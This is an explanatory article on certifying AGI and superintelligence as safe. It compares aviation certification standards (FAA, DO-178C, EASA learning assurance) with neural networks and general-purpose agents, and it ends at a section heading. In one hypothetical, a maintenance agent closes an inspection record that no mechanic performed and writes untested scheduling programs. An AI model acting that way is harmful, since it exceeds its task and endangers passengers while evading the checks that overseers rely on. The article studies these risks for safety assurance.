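# Can AGI or Superintelligence Be Certified as Safe? Existing Standards, Their Gaps and the Proposals

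## What certification is, and what counts as AGI or superintelligence

Certification is a formal finding, by an authorised body other than the maker, that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. An airliner, for example, must be certified before it carries passengers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Whether anyone could certify such a system as safe depends first on what a certificate means, which is narrower and more conditional than the everyday phrase "certified safe" suggests.

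### What a certificate asserts

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as a third party's statement that an object fulfils specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the object's provider and have no interest in using the object. A manufacturer that makes the same statement about its own product issues a "declaration". An outside consultant's checks do not count as third-party work if the consultant acts under the manufacturer's control. By these definitions, an AI company that reports passing its own safety tests has made a declaration.

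An airliner's flap controller shows how the parts of a certificate fit together. This computer extends and retracts the movable wing surfaces that let the aircraft fly slowly enough to land. A certificate must first identify what is being certified. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that authorities certify aircraft computers and their software only as parts of a complete aircraft or engine. The finding therefore applies to an aircraft type with this controller in it, and the same controller must be assessed again if it is used in a different aircraft type.

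ISO/IEC define a specified requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated. For the controller, these might be that the flaps move to the position the pilot selects, that the left and right sides move together, and that the crew get a warning if either doesn't happen. The certificate doesn't cover an expectation that nobody stated, even a reasonable one.

The evidence can concern the product itself, such as test results or mathematical proofs, or how its makers built it, such as design reviews and the developers' qualifications. Rushby argues that all certification depends on an argument that links the evidence to a claim about safety, and that this argument must cover all operating conditions, including faults inside the system and bad behaviour in its surroundings. When an applicant follows a standard, the argument is mostly implicit, because the committee that wrote the standard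 worked it out for a whole class of systems. A safety case sets out the argument explicitly for one system.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but the process is less independent than the ISO/IEC definition implies. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers do much of the oversight. Rushby acknowledges that this can look questionable, but gives two reasons for it. Insiders may know a system more intimately than an external reviewer could, and the arrangement puts more people on the work.

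Last, the finding holds only under certain conditions. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of systems in large aircraft, the evidence that a disastrous failure will not occur in service depends on the aircraft being built, operated and maintained in the approved way. Anyone who modifies the design must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a short statement that the old assessment still applies, or a plan for showing compliance anew. Certifying bodies in other fields can similarly repeat their checks at intervals, suspend a certificate, or withdraw it when the object no longer meets the requirements.

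Certification does not mean that nothing will go wrong. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee, and according to Rushby, safety certification is meant to assure society that a system poses no *unacceptable* risk of harm. Somebody therefore has to decide what risk is acceptable before the assessor starts work.

Products, processes, systems and persons can all be certified, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a public explainer from an international accreditation body that has since closed. It adds that people most often associate the word with ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. A personal certificate, such as a welder's, attests to someone's competence. A management-system certificate means that an organisation has procedures of the required kind and follows them. A firm that makes aircraft flap controllers may hold one, but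 that does not show that its controllers will move the flaps. Similarly, a company can obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI without any outsider having certified any of its models. Under the rules that ISO/IEC (2012) set for bodies that certify products, such a body may be governmental or private, with or without regulatory power.

### Law, regulation, standard and means of compliance

Industry standards are separate from the law, though people often speak of them as if they were the same. The distinction is clear in American aviation, where Congress passes the statutes that give the FAA its authority, and the FAA issues regulations that bind manufacturers. For the systems of large aircraft, the central regulation is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires failures to be less likely the more harm they would do. The regulation is brief and does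 not prescribe a method for meeting this requirement.

The method comes from guidance and from voluntary standards that industry committees write, such as DO-178C for aircraft software. The regulator accepts these as "means of compliance", which are ways of showing that a design meets the regulation. The FAA states that its own circular lacks the force of law, that using it is voluntary, and that the agency will consider other methods an applicant proposes. Even when an applicant follows the circular, the agency may ask for more if it learns that the recommended method would not make the aircraft comply with the regulation.

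For each new aircraft type, as Rushby describes it, the authority first consults the manufacturer and sets the "certification basis", meaning the regulations that apply plus any special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance. A component that does not fit the existing software standard may therefore still be certified, but its maker has to find another method and persuade the regulator to accept it. That has been the hard part for AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* stated that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI.

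### How aviation sets the bar

In aviation, the required level of safety depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Engineers list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped doing it, did it incorrectly, or did it without being commanded. If the flaps stick in place, the crew can often land faster on a longer runway, so an assessor might classify the failure as minor or major. If the flaps extend on only one wing, the uneven lift could roll the aircraft beyond the pilots' ability to correct it. That failure would be catastrophic, a term the FAA reserves for failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

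The FAA limits how often a failure may occur based on how severe it would be. Severity also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorously the software must be developed under the software standard.

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
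| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew may be unable to cope | About 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slight extra workload or discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

One in a billion per flight hour corresponds to one failure in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure has a modest origin. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget of one in ten million for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred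 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Rushby reports a second way to derive the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one failure condition has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring in that fleet. Across a hundred such conditions, though, about one occurrence is expected, and modern types have fleets far larger than 100. The target is a convention that has worked well in service, which is the FAA's stated reason for keeping it. The agency also cautions that the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

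Meeting the number is not enough, because the regulation also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The designer of the flap system might therefore add a separate lock that stops the flaps when the two sides diverge, so that a catastrophe would take two failures. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lock has already failed without anyone noticing, the controller may produce the dangerous fault no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. This multiplication holds only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA expects applicants to look for common causes that would make both devices fail at once.

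This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at measurable rates, but a software mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it relies instead on disciplined development, with more discipline where a failure would do more harm. Software that could extend one flap without the other is assigned to Level A. Nobody measures its failure rate to show that it is one in a billion. Its developers assemble much more evidence that the code is correct, and the regulator accepts this as sufficient for a function that must fail that rarely. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because more evidence of correctness is not obviously the same as a lower failure rate, and he writes that the problem has received little attention.

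### AGI, superintelligence and general-purpose AI

AGI and superintelligence are less precisely defined than a catastrophic failure condition, and no safety standard supplies a test for either. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the leading AI developers use several definitions of superintelligence, which typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The term AGI is equally loose, because it doesn't specify which tasks count, which people a system is compared with, or how many failures it may have and still qualify.

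The vagueness of the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" already matters for classifying existing systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

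Neither term describes something an authority could certify, because there is no agreed test for which products qualify and, more importantly, no stated function. According to the FAA's summary, aviation rules ensure that a system performs its *intended function* and introduces no unacceptable hazard. The flap controller's function can be stated in one sentence, and assessors derive its hazards, severity classes and assurance level from it. An assessor cannot derive a list of functions from "do most intellectual tasks", and so has no list of failures to classify.

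A product that some people would call AGI could in principle be certified for a defined job, as computers in airliners already are. No authority certifies "computers" as a category, but every modern airliner carries dozens of them under a valid certificate, each with a defined job. Open-ended systems are harder to certify because nobody can list their tasks, inputs and actions before use, and a system can be open-ended while falling well short of any definition of AGI.

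The European Union's AI Act uses a similar-sounding term, "general-purpose AI model", for something different from AGI, a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" in much the same sense. Neither definition compares the model with people, so a model can meet the legal definition without anyone having to decide whether it is AGI.

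On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, published in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. An American announcement about the safety of a "Super Intelligence" system may therefore concern ordinary software, such as a spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies, although it requires officials to draft a new legal definition for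 Congress to consider. In early December Giella still found agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same page.

Serious people defend four positions on whether AGI or superintelligence in the older sense could be certified as safe. Some hold that only bounded systems can qualify, because an assessor cannot list the functions of any other kind. Others would certify a general model one use at a time, with a separate approval for each declared setting. A third group wants a new regime for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, in which an authority would approve each one based on a safety case. The most demanding position is that developers must prove a superintelligence safe before they build it, and that governments should prohibit it until someone can.

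## Why aircraft software standards do not fit systems that learn

Four industry standards guide most of the work of showing that an aircraft computer is safe. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, ARP4761A their safety assessment, DO-178C their software and DO-254 their electronic hardware. Together they require a developer to link every part of a design to a requirement, and every requirement to a test. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data instead of written instructions, so its developer cannot link each part of it to a requirement. The developer of a general-purpose system also has no defined set of requirements to start from.

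### From aircraft requirement to tested code

Development starts with the aircraft's functions. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how engineers allocate each function to a system and, under ARP4761A, classify the effects of its failure. For the flap controller, the aircraft requirement might be that the crew can extend the flaps for landing without the aircraft rolling. Under ARP4754B, the engineers turn this into system requirements, such as stopping the flaps when the left and right sides diverge. They also choose the architecture, including any backup devices, and assign the assurance level.

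DO-178C divides software requirements into two layers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, such as extending the flaps only if the pilot has commanded it, the airspeed is below a limit and the flaps on both wings are aligned. Low-level requirements add the detail a programmer needs, such as the limit in knots and how often to check the alignment. At Level D, the developer may only have to give assurance for the high-level requirements, while from Level C upwards the standard's objectives cover both layers. DO-254 applies similar discipline to complex chips but exempts parts simple enough to test comprehensively.

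Traceability between these layers lets an assessor follow a line of code up to the aircraft requirement it serves, or follow a requirement down to the tests that check it. This reveals unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement.

Developers write the tests from the requirements, using both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as those from a failed airspeed sensor. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the software contains a function that no requirement covers. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and Level B also requires them to produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome.

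The flap decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough:

| Test | Pilot selects extension | Airspeed below limit | Sides aligned | Flaps extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pilot's selection, so they show that the selection matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for airspeed, and tests 1 and 4 for alignment. Three tests would not be enough, because if the first two differed only in selection and the last two only in airspeed, the first and last would differ in both, and no pair would isolate alignment. By the same reasoning, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to try every combination.

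At least one of the four tests would have failed if the programmer had written "or" in place of either "and", or had forgotten the alignment check. The tests can't show that the airspeed limit is right or that three conditions are enough, so the assessor relies on the requirements for that.

### Full coverage of a network that finds runways

Nobody can write requirements this precise for recognising a runway. Runways may be wet, snow-covered, in shadow or partly hidden by trees, and a rule that handles one case is likely to fail in another. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses a neural network instead. The network locates the runway in a camera image, and conventional software converts that location into landing guidance. In March 2021 the company Daedalean tested the system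 on two flights over Florida, with FAA researchers present. The team reported that it performed well over 18 approaches and that they understood its failures.

To train such a network, people mark the runway in many images. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the network's answers match the marks. The code that runs the trained network is short. It repeatedly multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The ability to find runways lies in the weights, which structural coverage doesn't examine.

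Every image therefore passes through nearly all the same code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Often the only branches in such code are those that replace negative sums with zero, and an ordinary image usually produces both positive and negative sums, so a few images could satisfy even the Level A measure.

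Coverage is informative for the flap controller because its code shows where the behaviour changes. The program treats all airspeeds below the limit alike, so a test at one of them can stand for the rest. No line of the network's code marks the boundary between images in which it finds the runway and images in which it mistakes a road for one. Even a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms, and a correct answer on one does not prove that the network will be right about a slightly different one.

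In a presentation on certifying machine learning, Cofer (2023) said that full coverage of a network fails to reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements and insufficient data. Coverage is supposed to expose these faults in ordinary software. Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead of executed lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover a network's behaviour the way counting lines covers a program's.

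### Where the chain breaks

In ordinary engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can explain why it is sufficient. According to the FAA, "those links are broken" between the requirement for a component and the trained network that is supposed to meet it. The network's weights take the place of the low-level requirements, and nobody can say which higher requirement a particular weight serves.

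The old methods still work below the break. The FAA treats a trained network as a mathematical function and describes putting that function into software as entirely traditional. Engineers train networks on powerful computers and then move them to much smaller ones on the aircraft, which can introduce what Bezzecchi and colleagues call subtle discrepancies, but a developer can check for those. The developer may then have excellent evidence that the aircraft is running exactly the network that came out of training, but very little that the network finds runways.

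One way to repair the chain is to treat the training data as the lower layer of requirements. A requirement that the system work on wet runways at dusk then leads to a requirement for images of those conditions, and an assessor can check that the images exist. Luettig and colleagues accept this approach but still see a gap between what the data contain and what the network does. The data alone are also a poor basis for judging whether they are complete. If they include no images of snow-covered runways, a network that fails in snow still conforms to them, so someone has to state the need for snow separately.

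An accuracy requirement doesn't close the gap either. Luettig and colleagues describe a network that must recognise an object with 98 per cent probability. Tests can show that it does so on a set of validation images, but the safety engineer still has to show that errors in the other 2 per cent can't endanger the aircraft, and that the 98 per cent will hold for images nobody has collected.

Hardware is a smaller problem. Chips designed to run neural networks are generally too complex for the DO-254 exemption, and their makers are reluctant to disclose the internal details an assessor would want. A small network can avoid these problems by running on a less powerful computer that is already approved for aircraft.

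### Why failure analysis also falters

Engineers traditionally analyse failures from the bottom up by listing a system's parts, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. A position sensor on the flaps can lose its signal, stick at one value or drift, and an engineer can work out what the controller would do in each case. A neural network's weights don't have failure modes like these. The FAA warns that a trained system's anomalous behaviour may not be identified, "or even identifiable".

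The network can also fail when nothing in it has broken. Luettig and colleagues describe how conditions in service can drift away from those in the training data, making a system unreliable even if its developers made no mistake. Like wear in a mechanical part, this happens over time and by chance, but safety engineers have no accepted method for calculating its rate. They therefore have no number to enter for the network when they calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

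Redundancy is also harder to justify with neural networks. Suppose two networks each misplace the runway on one approach in 1,000, and the aircraft goes around whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one approach in a million. If they learned from the same images and both fail in low sun on wet concrete, both could be wrong as often as once in 1,000 approaches. Developers of conventional software reduce such common faults by using different programming languages, compilers and processors. Luettig and colleagues consider it an open question how much the networks' training data, structure and starting weights would have to differ.

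Top-down analysis works much better for neural networks. An engineer can ask what would happen if the landing guidance were wrong and gave no warning, without knowing why the network might err. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed that condition. Luettig and colleagues did the same kind of analysis for a network that identifies the lamps wired to an aircraft computer. Reporting the wrong colour of lamp has no safety effect, but if the network mistakes another device for a lamp, the computer could start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic. They could sort these errors by severity because the network performs only one task.

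### What the industry's own reviews concluded

The industry documented most of these problems early. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), by a research group with members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, found that existing assurance processes depend on explicitly specified behaviour, which machine learning lacks. The group also searched the large literature on machine learning and found little research on safety assurance.

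SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many aviation standards, followed with a joint gap analysis known as the Statement of Concerns. SAE published it in the United States as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), and EUROCAE published it in Europe as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). They wrote it to establish why the existing standards are unreliable for AI before a committee wrote a new one. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the conclusion that the existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

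According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the Statement's concerns besides traceability include gaps in the training data, which can produce unintended behaviour that conventional checks miss, and outputs that neither designers nor users may be able to explain. A network described by probabilities also has to work with systems designed for definite answers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date for the committee's planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

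Later reviews have mostly reached the same conclusion. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports interviews with six practitioners and researchers, who all said that existing standards assume deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring in flight and restrictions on the system's design each meet only some of the objectives. These documents are not fully independent, because the same companies and regulators contributed to several of them. But many of these organisations want to put neural networks on aircraft, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

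### The engineers' reply

Some of the same engineers reject the conclusion that learned systems are unpredictable or inherently unsafe. Aerospace America reported on a panel from NASA, Collins Aerospace, Joby and Merlin that dismissed the claims "All AI is non-deterministic" and "AI systems are not safe" as myths. The panel also denied that certifying AI requires a whole new set of assurance methods. Three of the four panellists worked for companies with a commercial interest in the answer, but their point about determinism is correct. Once training stops and the developer freezes the weights, the network performs a fixed calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom sat on the panel, write that its outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable".

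*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* takes the opposite view, that a trained network violates DO-178C's assumption of determinism. The disagreement arises largely because "determinism" is used for two properties, and the standards require both. A runway network with frozen weights is repeatable, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same image. But freezing the weights does not let an engineer check step by step that those answers follow from a written requirement, which is the second property.

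Large language models can also lack repeatability. They commonly choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out, even a fixed model may answer the same question differently twice. Always choosing the likeliest word can largely remove this variation and make tests repeatable, but the link between requirement and behaviour would still be missing.

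Aviation also uses equipment whose performance is uncertain. Luettig and colleagues cite satellite navigation, which must be accurate to within 0.124 nautical miles (about 230 metres) with 95 per cent probability for flights under visual rules. The receiver must warn the pilot when its data are unusable, although pilots have reported some that did not. By analogy, a runway network could be acceptable if its errors were well measured and something else on the aircraft caught the dangerous ones.

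The engineers' best support comes from attempts to apply the standards. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) showed that a machine-learning system can satisfy the DO-178C objectives for Level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) went up to Level C with a network that reads the signs beside runways. The project analysed 23 additional objectives and met 14 directly. Four more concerned testing the executable code, and the project covered these by testing the network model. It justified the last five through the design of the surrounding system.

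These results are good evidence that some learned components can comply. But they cover only functions whose failure would be classed as major at worst, and for five objectives the argument depended on the rest of the system. A network that guides an automatic landing with no pilot watching could cause a catastrophe, so it would need Level A evidence, which nobody has yet shown how to produce.

### The gaps that come only with generality

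The four standards and the reviews of them concern components with a defined job. A general-purpose agent, meaning a general model that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools, inherits all the problems of the runway network. It also lacks four things that the standards take for granted:

| What the standards need | Network that finds runways | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
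| Link from requirement to design | Broken at the weights | Broken at the weights |
| Accepted measure of sufficient testing | Missing | Missing |
| Complete analysis of internal failures | Missing | Missing |
| Stated intended function | Locate the runway in an image | Missing: "do what the user asks" |
| Declared operational domain | Set runways, distances, angles and light | Missing: any text, image or file |
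| List of hazards | Derived from the function | Missing: depends on each use |
| Fixed set of actions | Report a position | Missing: whatever its tools allow |

Suppose an airline gives such an agent access to its maintenance records, its email and a computer for running code, and asks the agent to keep the fleet flying.

The runway network's chain is broken in the middle, but both ends are intact, so engineers can compare the finished system's performance with the original requirement. The FAA suggests compensating for the break this way, with heavy stress testing of the component and further tests of the whole aircraft. The instruction "Keep the fleet flying" is too vague to serve as an intended function, because a tester could not tell a pass from a fail.

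The airline could test the model on a narrower job, such as finding overdue inspections, but it would then have to deal with everything else the model can do. Overarching Properties, an assurance framework developed with NASA and the FAA, requires "innocuity", meaning that any part of a system not needed for its intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect. Nearly all of a runway network is needed for its task, whereas a general model that looks for overdue inspections can also write software and persuasive emails. The FAA already considers innocuity the largest challenge in assuring AI, and its roadmap was written for far narrower systems.

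Developers use an operational domain to decide what data to collect, and assessors use it to decide what to test. Balduzzi and colleagues set operating limits for their landing system and measured how well their data covered the range of aircraft positions within those limits. They also built a detector for images unlike those in training. The maintenance agent, however, may receive a scanned logbook, a supplier's contract or an angry email in any language. Nobody can measure how much of that range the test data cover, and nobody has defined the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector would need.

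Without a list of hazards, an assessor has no basis for setting the agent's assurance level under ARP4761A. A wrong answer might misstate the canteen's opening hours or the torque for an engine bolt. Assuming the worst and assigning Level A to everything would settle how rigorous the work must be, but the engineers still wouldn't know which failures to test for or guard against.

The effects of an error are harder to contain when a system can use tools. The runway network can affect the flight controls only through a position report, and a simple monitor can reject a report that jumps 300 metres between two images. AVSI concluded that such monitors could maintain adequate safety if they can detect and stop out-of-bounds behaviour in time. Closing an inspection record is a normal action for the maintenance agent, but it is dangerous if no mechanic has done the inspection, and a monitor can't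 tell that from the command alone.

An agent that can run code can also write new programs after the assessment. If one of those programs recalculates the inspection schedule, the safety of aircraft could depend on software that has no requirements, traceability or tests.

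## What aviation regulators will certify, and why they exclude general intelligence

Aviation regulators have responded to these problems by restricting what applicants may submit. In Europe and the United States, they will consider a machine-learning component that has a stated function and declared operating conditions. They want to start with uses where a failure would do limited harm and allow more as they gain experience. None of their texts provides for a system of unlimited scope, and a European draft of June 2026 excludes AGI by name.

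Most of the technical detail comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sets out its plan, and the agency develops the guidance in a series of "concept papers", which are not law. In Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA offers a first set of usable objectives and warns that the guidance does not guarantee approval.

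EASA can still make the objectives binding on a particular project. After applicants proposed putting neural networks into aircraft systems, it issued a "special condition", *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which required them to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA explained that the topic was new and that its existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

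### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA accepts that developers cannot trace a trained network's weights back to requirements, so its "learning assurance" approach draws much of the evidence from the data and the training instead. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements and performs well on unseen data (generalisation) and under foreseeable disturbances (robustness).

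The new methods apply only inside an "AI/ML constituent", a defined and bounded group of hardware and software items that includes at least one trained model. For the runway network described earlier, the constituent might contain the network, the code that resizes the camera images and the code that turns the network's output into a position. Existing standards continue to govern the rest of the aircraft.

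Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side and verification running up the right. EASA adds a second V for the data and the learning, which makes a W. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a published summary of the agency's latest concept paper, describes the first V as managing the data that shape the model and the second as managing its implementation. For the runway network, the work would run roughly as follows:

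1. The developers state what the constituent must do, such as locating the runway to within a given distance, and the conditions in which it must do so.
2. They derive requirements for the data, collect and label images, and check that the images represent those conditions.
3. They train the network and test it on images that they kept out of the training.
4. They convert the trained network into the software and hardware that will fly, and check that its behaviour has not changed.
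5. They test the finished constituent against the requirements from step 1, and then test the system and the aircraft.

Steps 2 and 3 produce evidence about the network's behaviour that DO-178C does not require, but they do not explain why the network gives a particular answer. EASA acknowledges this, and a separate part of its guidance covers the risk that remains when developers cannot fully open the "black box". EASA also acknowledges that current technology may be unable to meet some of its objectives.

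### The operational domain as a substitute for traceability

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA offers the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for the missing link between behaviour and requirement. The developers describe these conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system and might specify daylight, a list of airports and a minimum visibility. The operational design domain gives finer detail for the AI constituent, such as the range of camera angles and image brightness.

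If the aircraft later misjudges its position, an investigator can check whether the conditions were inside the declared domain and whether the test data covered them. This is weaker evidence than traceability because it shows that the developers tested the network in similar conditions, but not that any particular answer follows from a requirement. According to the same summary, EASA concedes that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty.

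A vague description of the domain would therefore weaken all the evidence built on it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that the two domains are central to learning assurance but that developers have no further guidance on defining them. It proposes a standard table format for doing so.

### Limits on authority and on criticality

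EASA classifies AI by how much authority a person hands over to it. Issue 02 used three levels, and the 2026 draft adds a Level 0 for AI that works in the background. Applied to an aircraft approaching a runway, they might look like this:

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts camera data in the background |
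| 1A | The person decides and acts; the AI sharpens what the person perceives | Highlights the runway on a display |
| 1B | The person decides and acts; the AI helps with the choice | Suggests abandoning the approach |
| 2A | The AI can act to help the person reach a goal; the person can override it | Steers towards the runway the pilot chose |
| 2B | The AI and the person work towards a shared goal; the person can override it | Replans the approach with the pilot as the weather changes |
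| 3A | The AI decides and acts; a person can step in when alerted | Lands a drone with an operator on call |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no person involved | Lands a drone with nobody supervising |

EASA expects the person in charge of the operation to remain accountable at Levels 1 and 2, as they are today. It wrote in 2024 that accountability at Level 3 would need separate thought, because nobody may be supervising when the system makes a decision.

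Criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do, is a separate limit. An AI that only advises can still be dangerous, for example if it shows the wrong altitude to a pilot flying in cloud. A robot that searches a closed runway for debris may act entirely alone yet do little damage when it fails.

Issue 02 sets the criticality limit according to how the model learned. Supervised learning, which was used to train the runway network, relies on labelled examples. EASA will initially accept such components only up to assurance level C, which corresponds to a major failure. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, such as groups of similar engine readings, and EASA will initially accept it only at level D. The agency also forbids developers from reducing the assurance level of items inside the constituent.

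EASA gives practical reasons for these limits. Operators have little experience with the guidance, and nobody yet has a means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, particularly those for bounding how much worse a model will perform on new data. The agency says it will revisit the limits once it has more experience.

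### How the 2026 draft admits language models but not AGI

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new scope includes Level 3 automation and two further kinds of AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding or penalising the results of its actions, and symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit base of facts and rules. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* adds that the draft covers large language models.

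The same summary reports that EASA limits the draft to "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It quotes the paper as saying that AGI "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". So EASA is willing to consider the technology behind today's most general systems, and operations without a human supervisor, but it still excludes general intelligence.

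These choices are consistent because a system's technique, its authority and the breadth of its job are different properties. A language model is a technique. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, a representative of the agency, places language models under "hybrid AI", next to systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The aviation uses it describes are all specific jobs, such as spotting other aircraft, inspecting parts for damage and detecting debris on runways.

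One use EASA examined in Issue 02 is an assistant that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot. If a developer built it with a language model, the model might be able to write poetry, but its job would be to suggest one frequency. The developer could list the valid frequencies for a route and test the model's suggestions against them. Ordinary software could then reject any suggestion not on the list.

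Level 3 concerns authority, and a system can have full authority over a narrow job. A system that taxis an empty aircraft to its parking stand with nobody watching would be at Level 3B, yet its developer can list the airports, the vehicles it may meet and the speeds it may reach. According to the summary, EASA proposes that such systems be overseen either by a remote person who can intervene when alerted or by an independent "operational oversight system" that can take the place of a watchful human. The designer of an oversight system for taxiing knows what the system must monitor, such as speed, position on the taxiway and distance to other aircraft.

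The summary gives no separate argument for excluding AGI, but one follows from EASA's method. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that a regulator might ask an applicant at the start, including what task the system supports, where its operational domain ends and what it should not be used for. The maker of the frequency assistant can answer all three in a page. The airline that asked its maintenance agent to "keep the fleet flying" could not answer any of them completely, so learning assurance could not begin.

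A company that buys a finished model usually cannot show how the model's maker chose the training data, so it cannot carry out the first V of the W process itself. According to the summary, EASA therefore allows off-the-shelf models, including language models, only under strict criticality limits and with careful evaluation of their performance.

General models can also help build and maintain aircraft without being certified. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities suggests that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could therefore use a general model to draft test cases, as long as the engineer checked each one. Without those checks, the model would need qualification in proportion to the risk. The exclusion of AGI thus applies to systems whose outputs people rely on for safety.

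### From guidance to European rules

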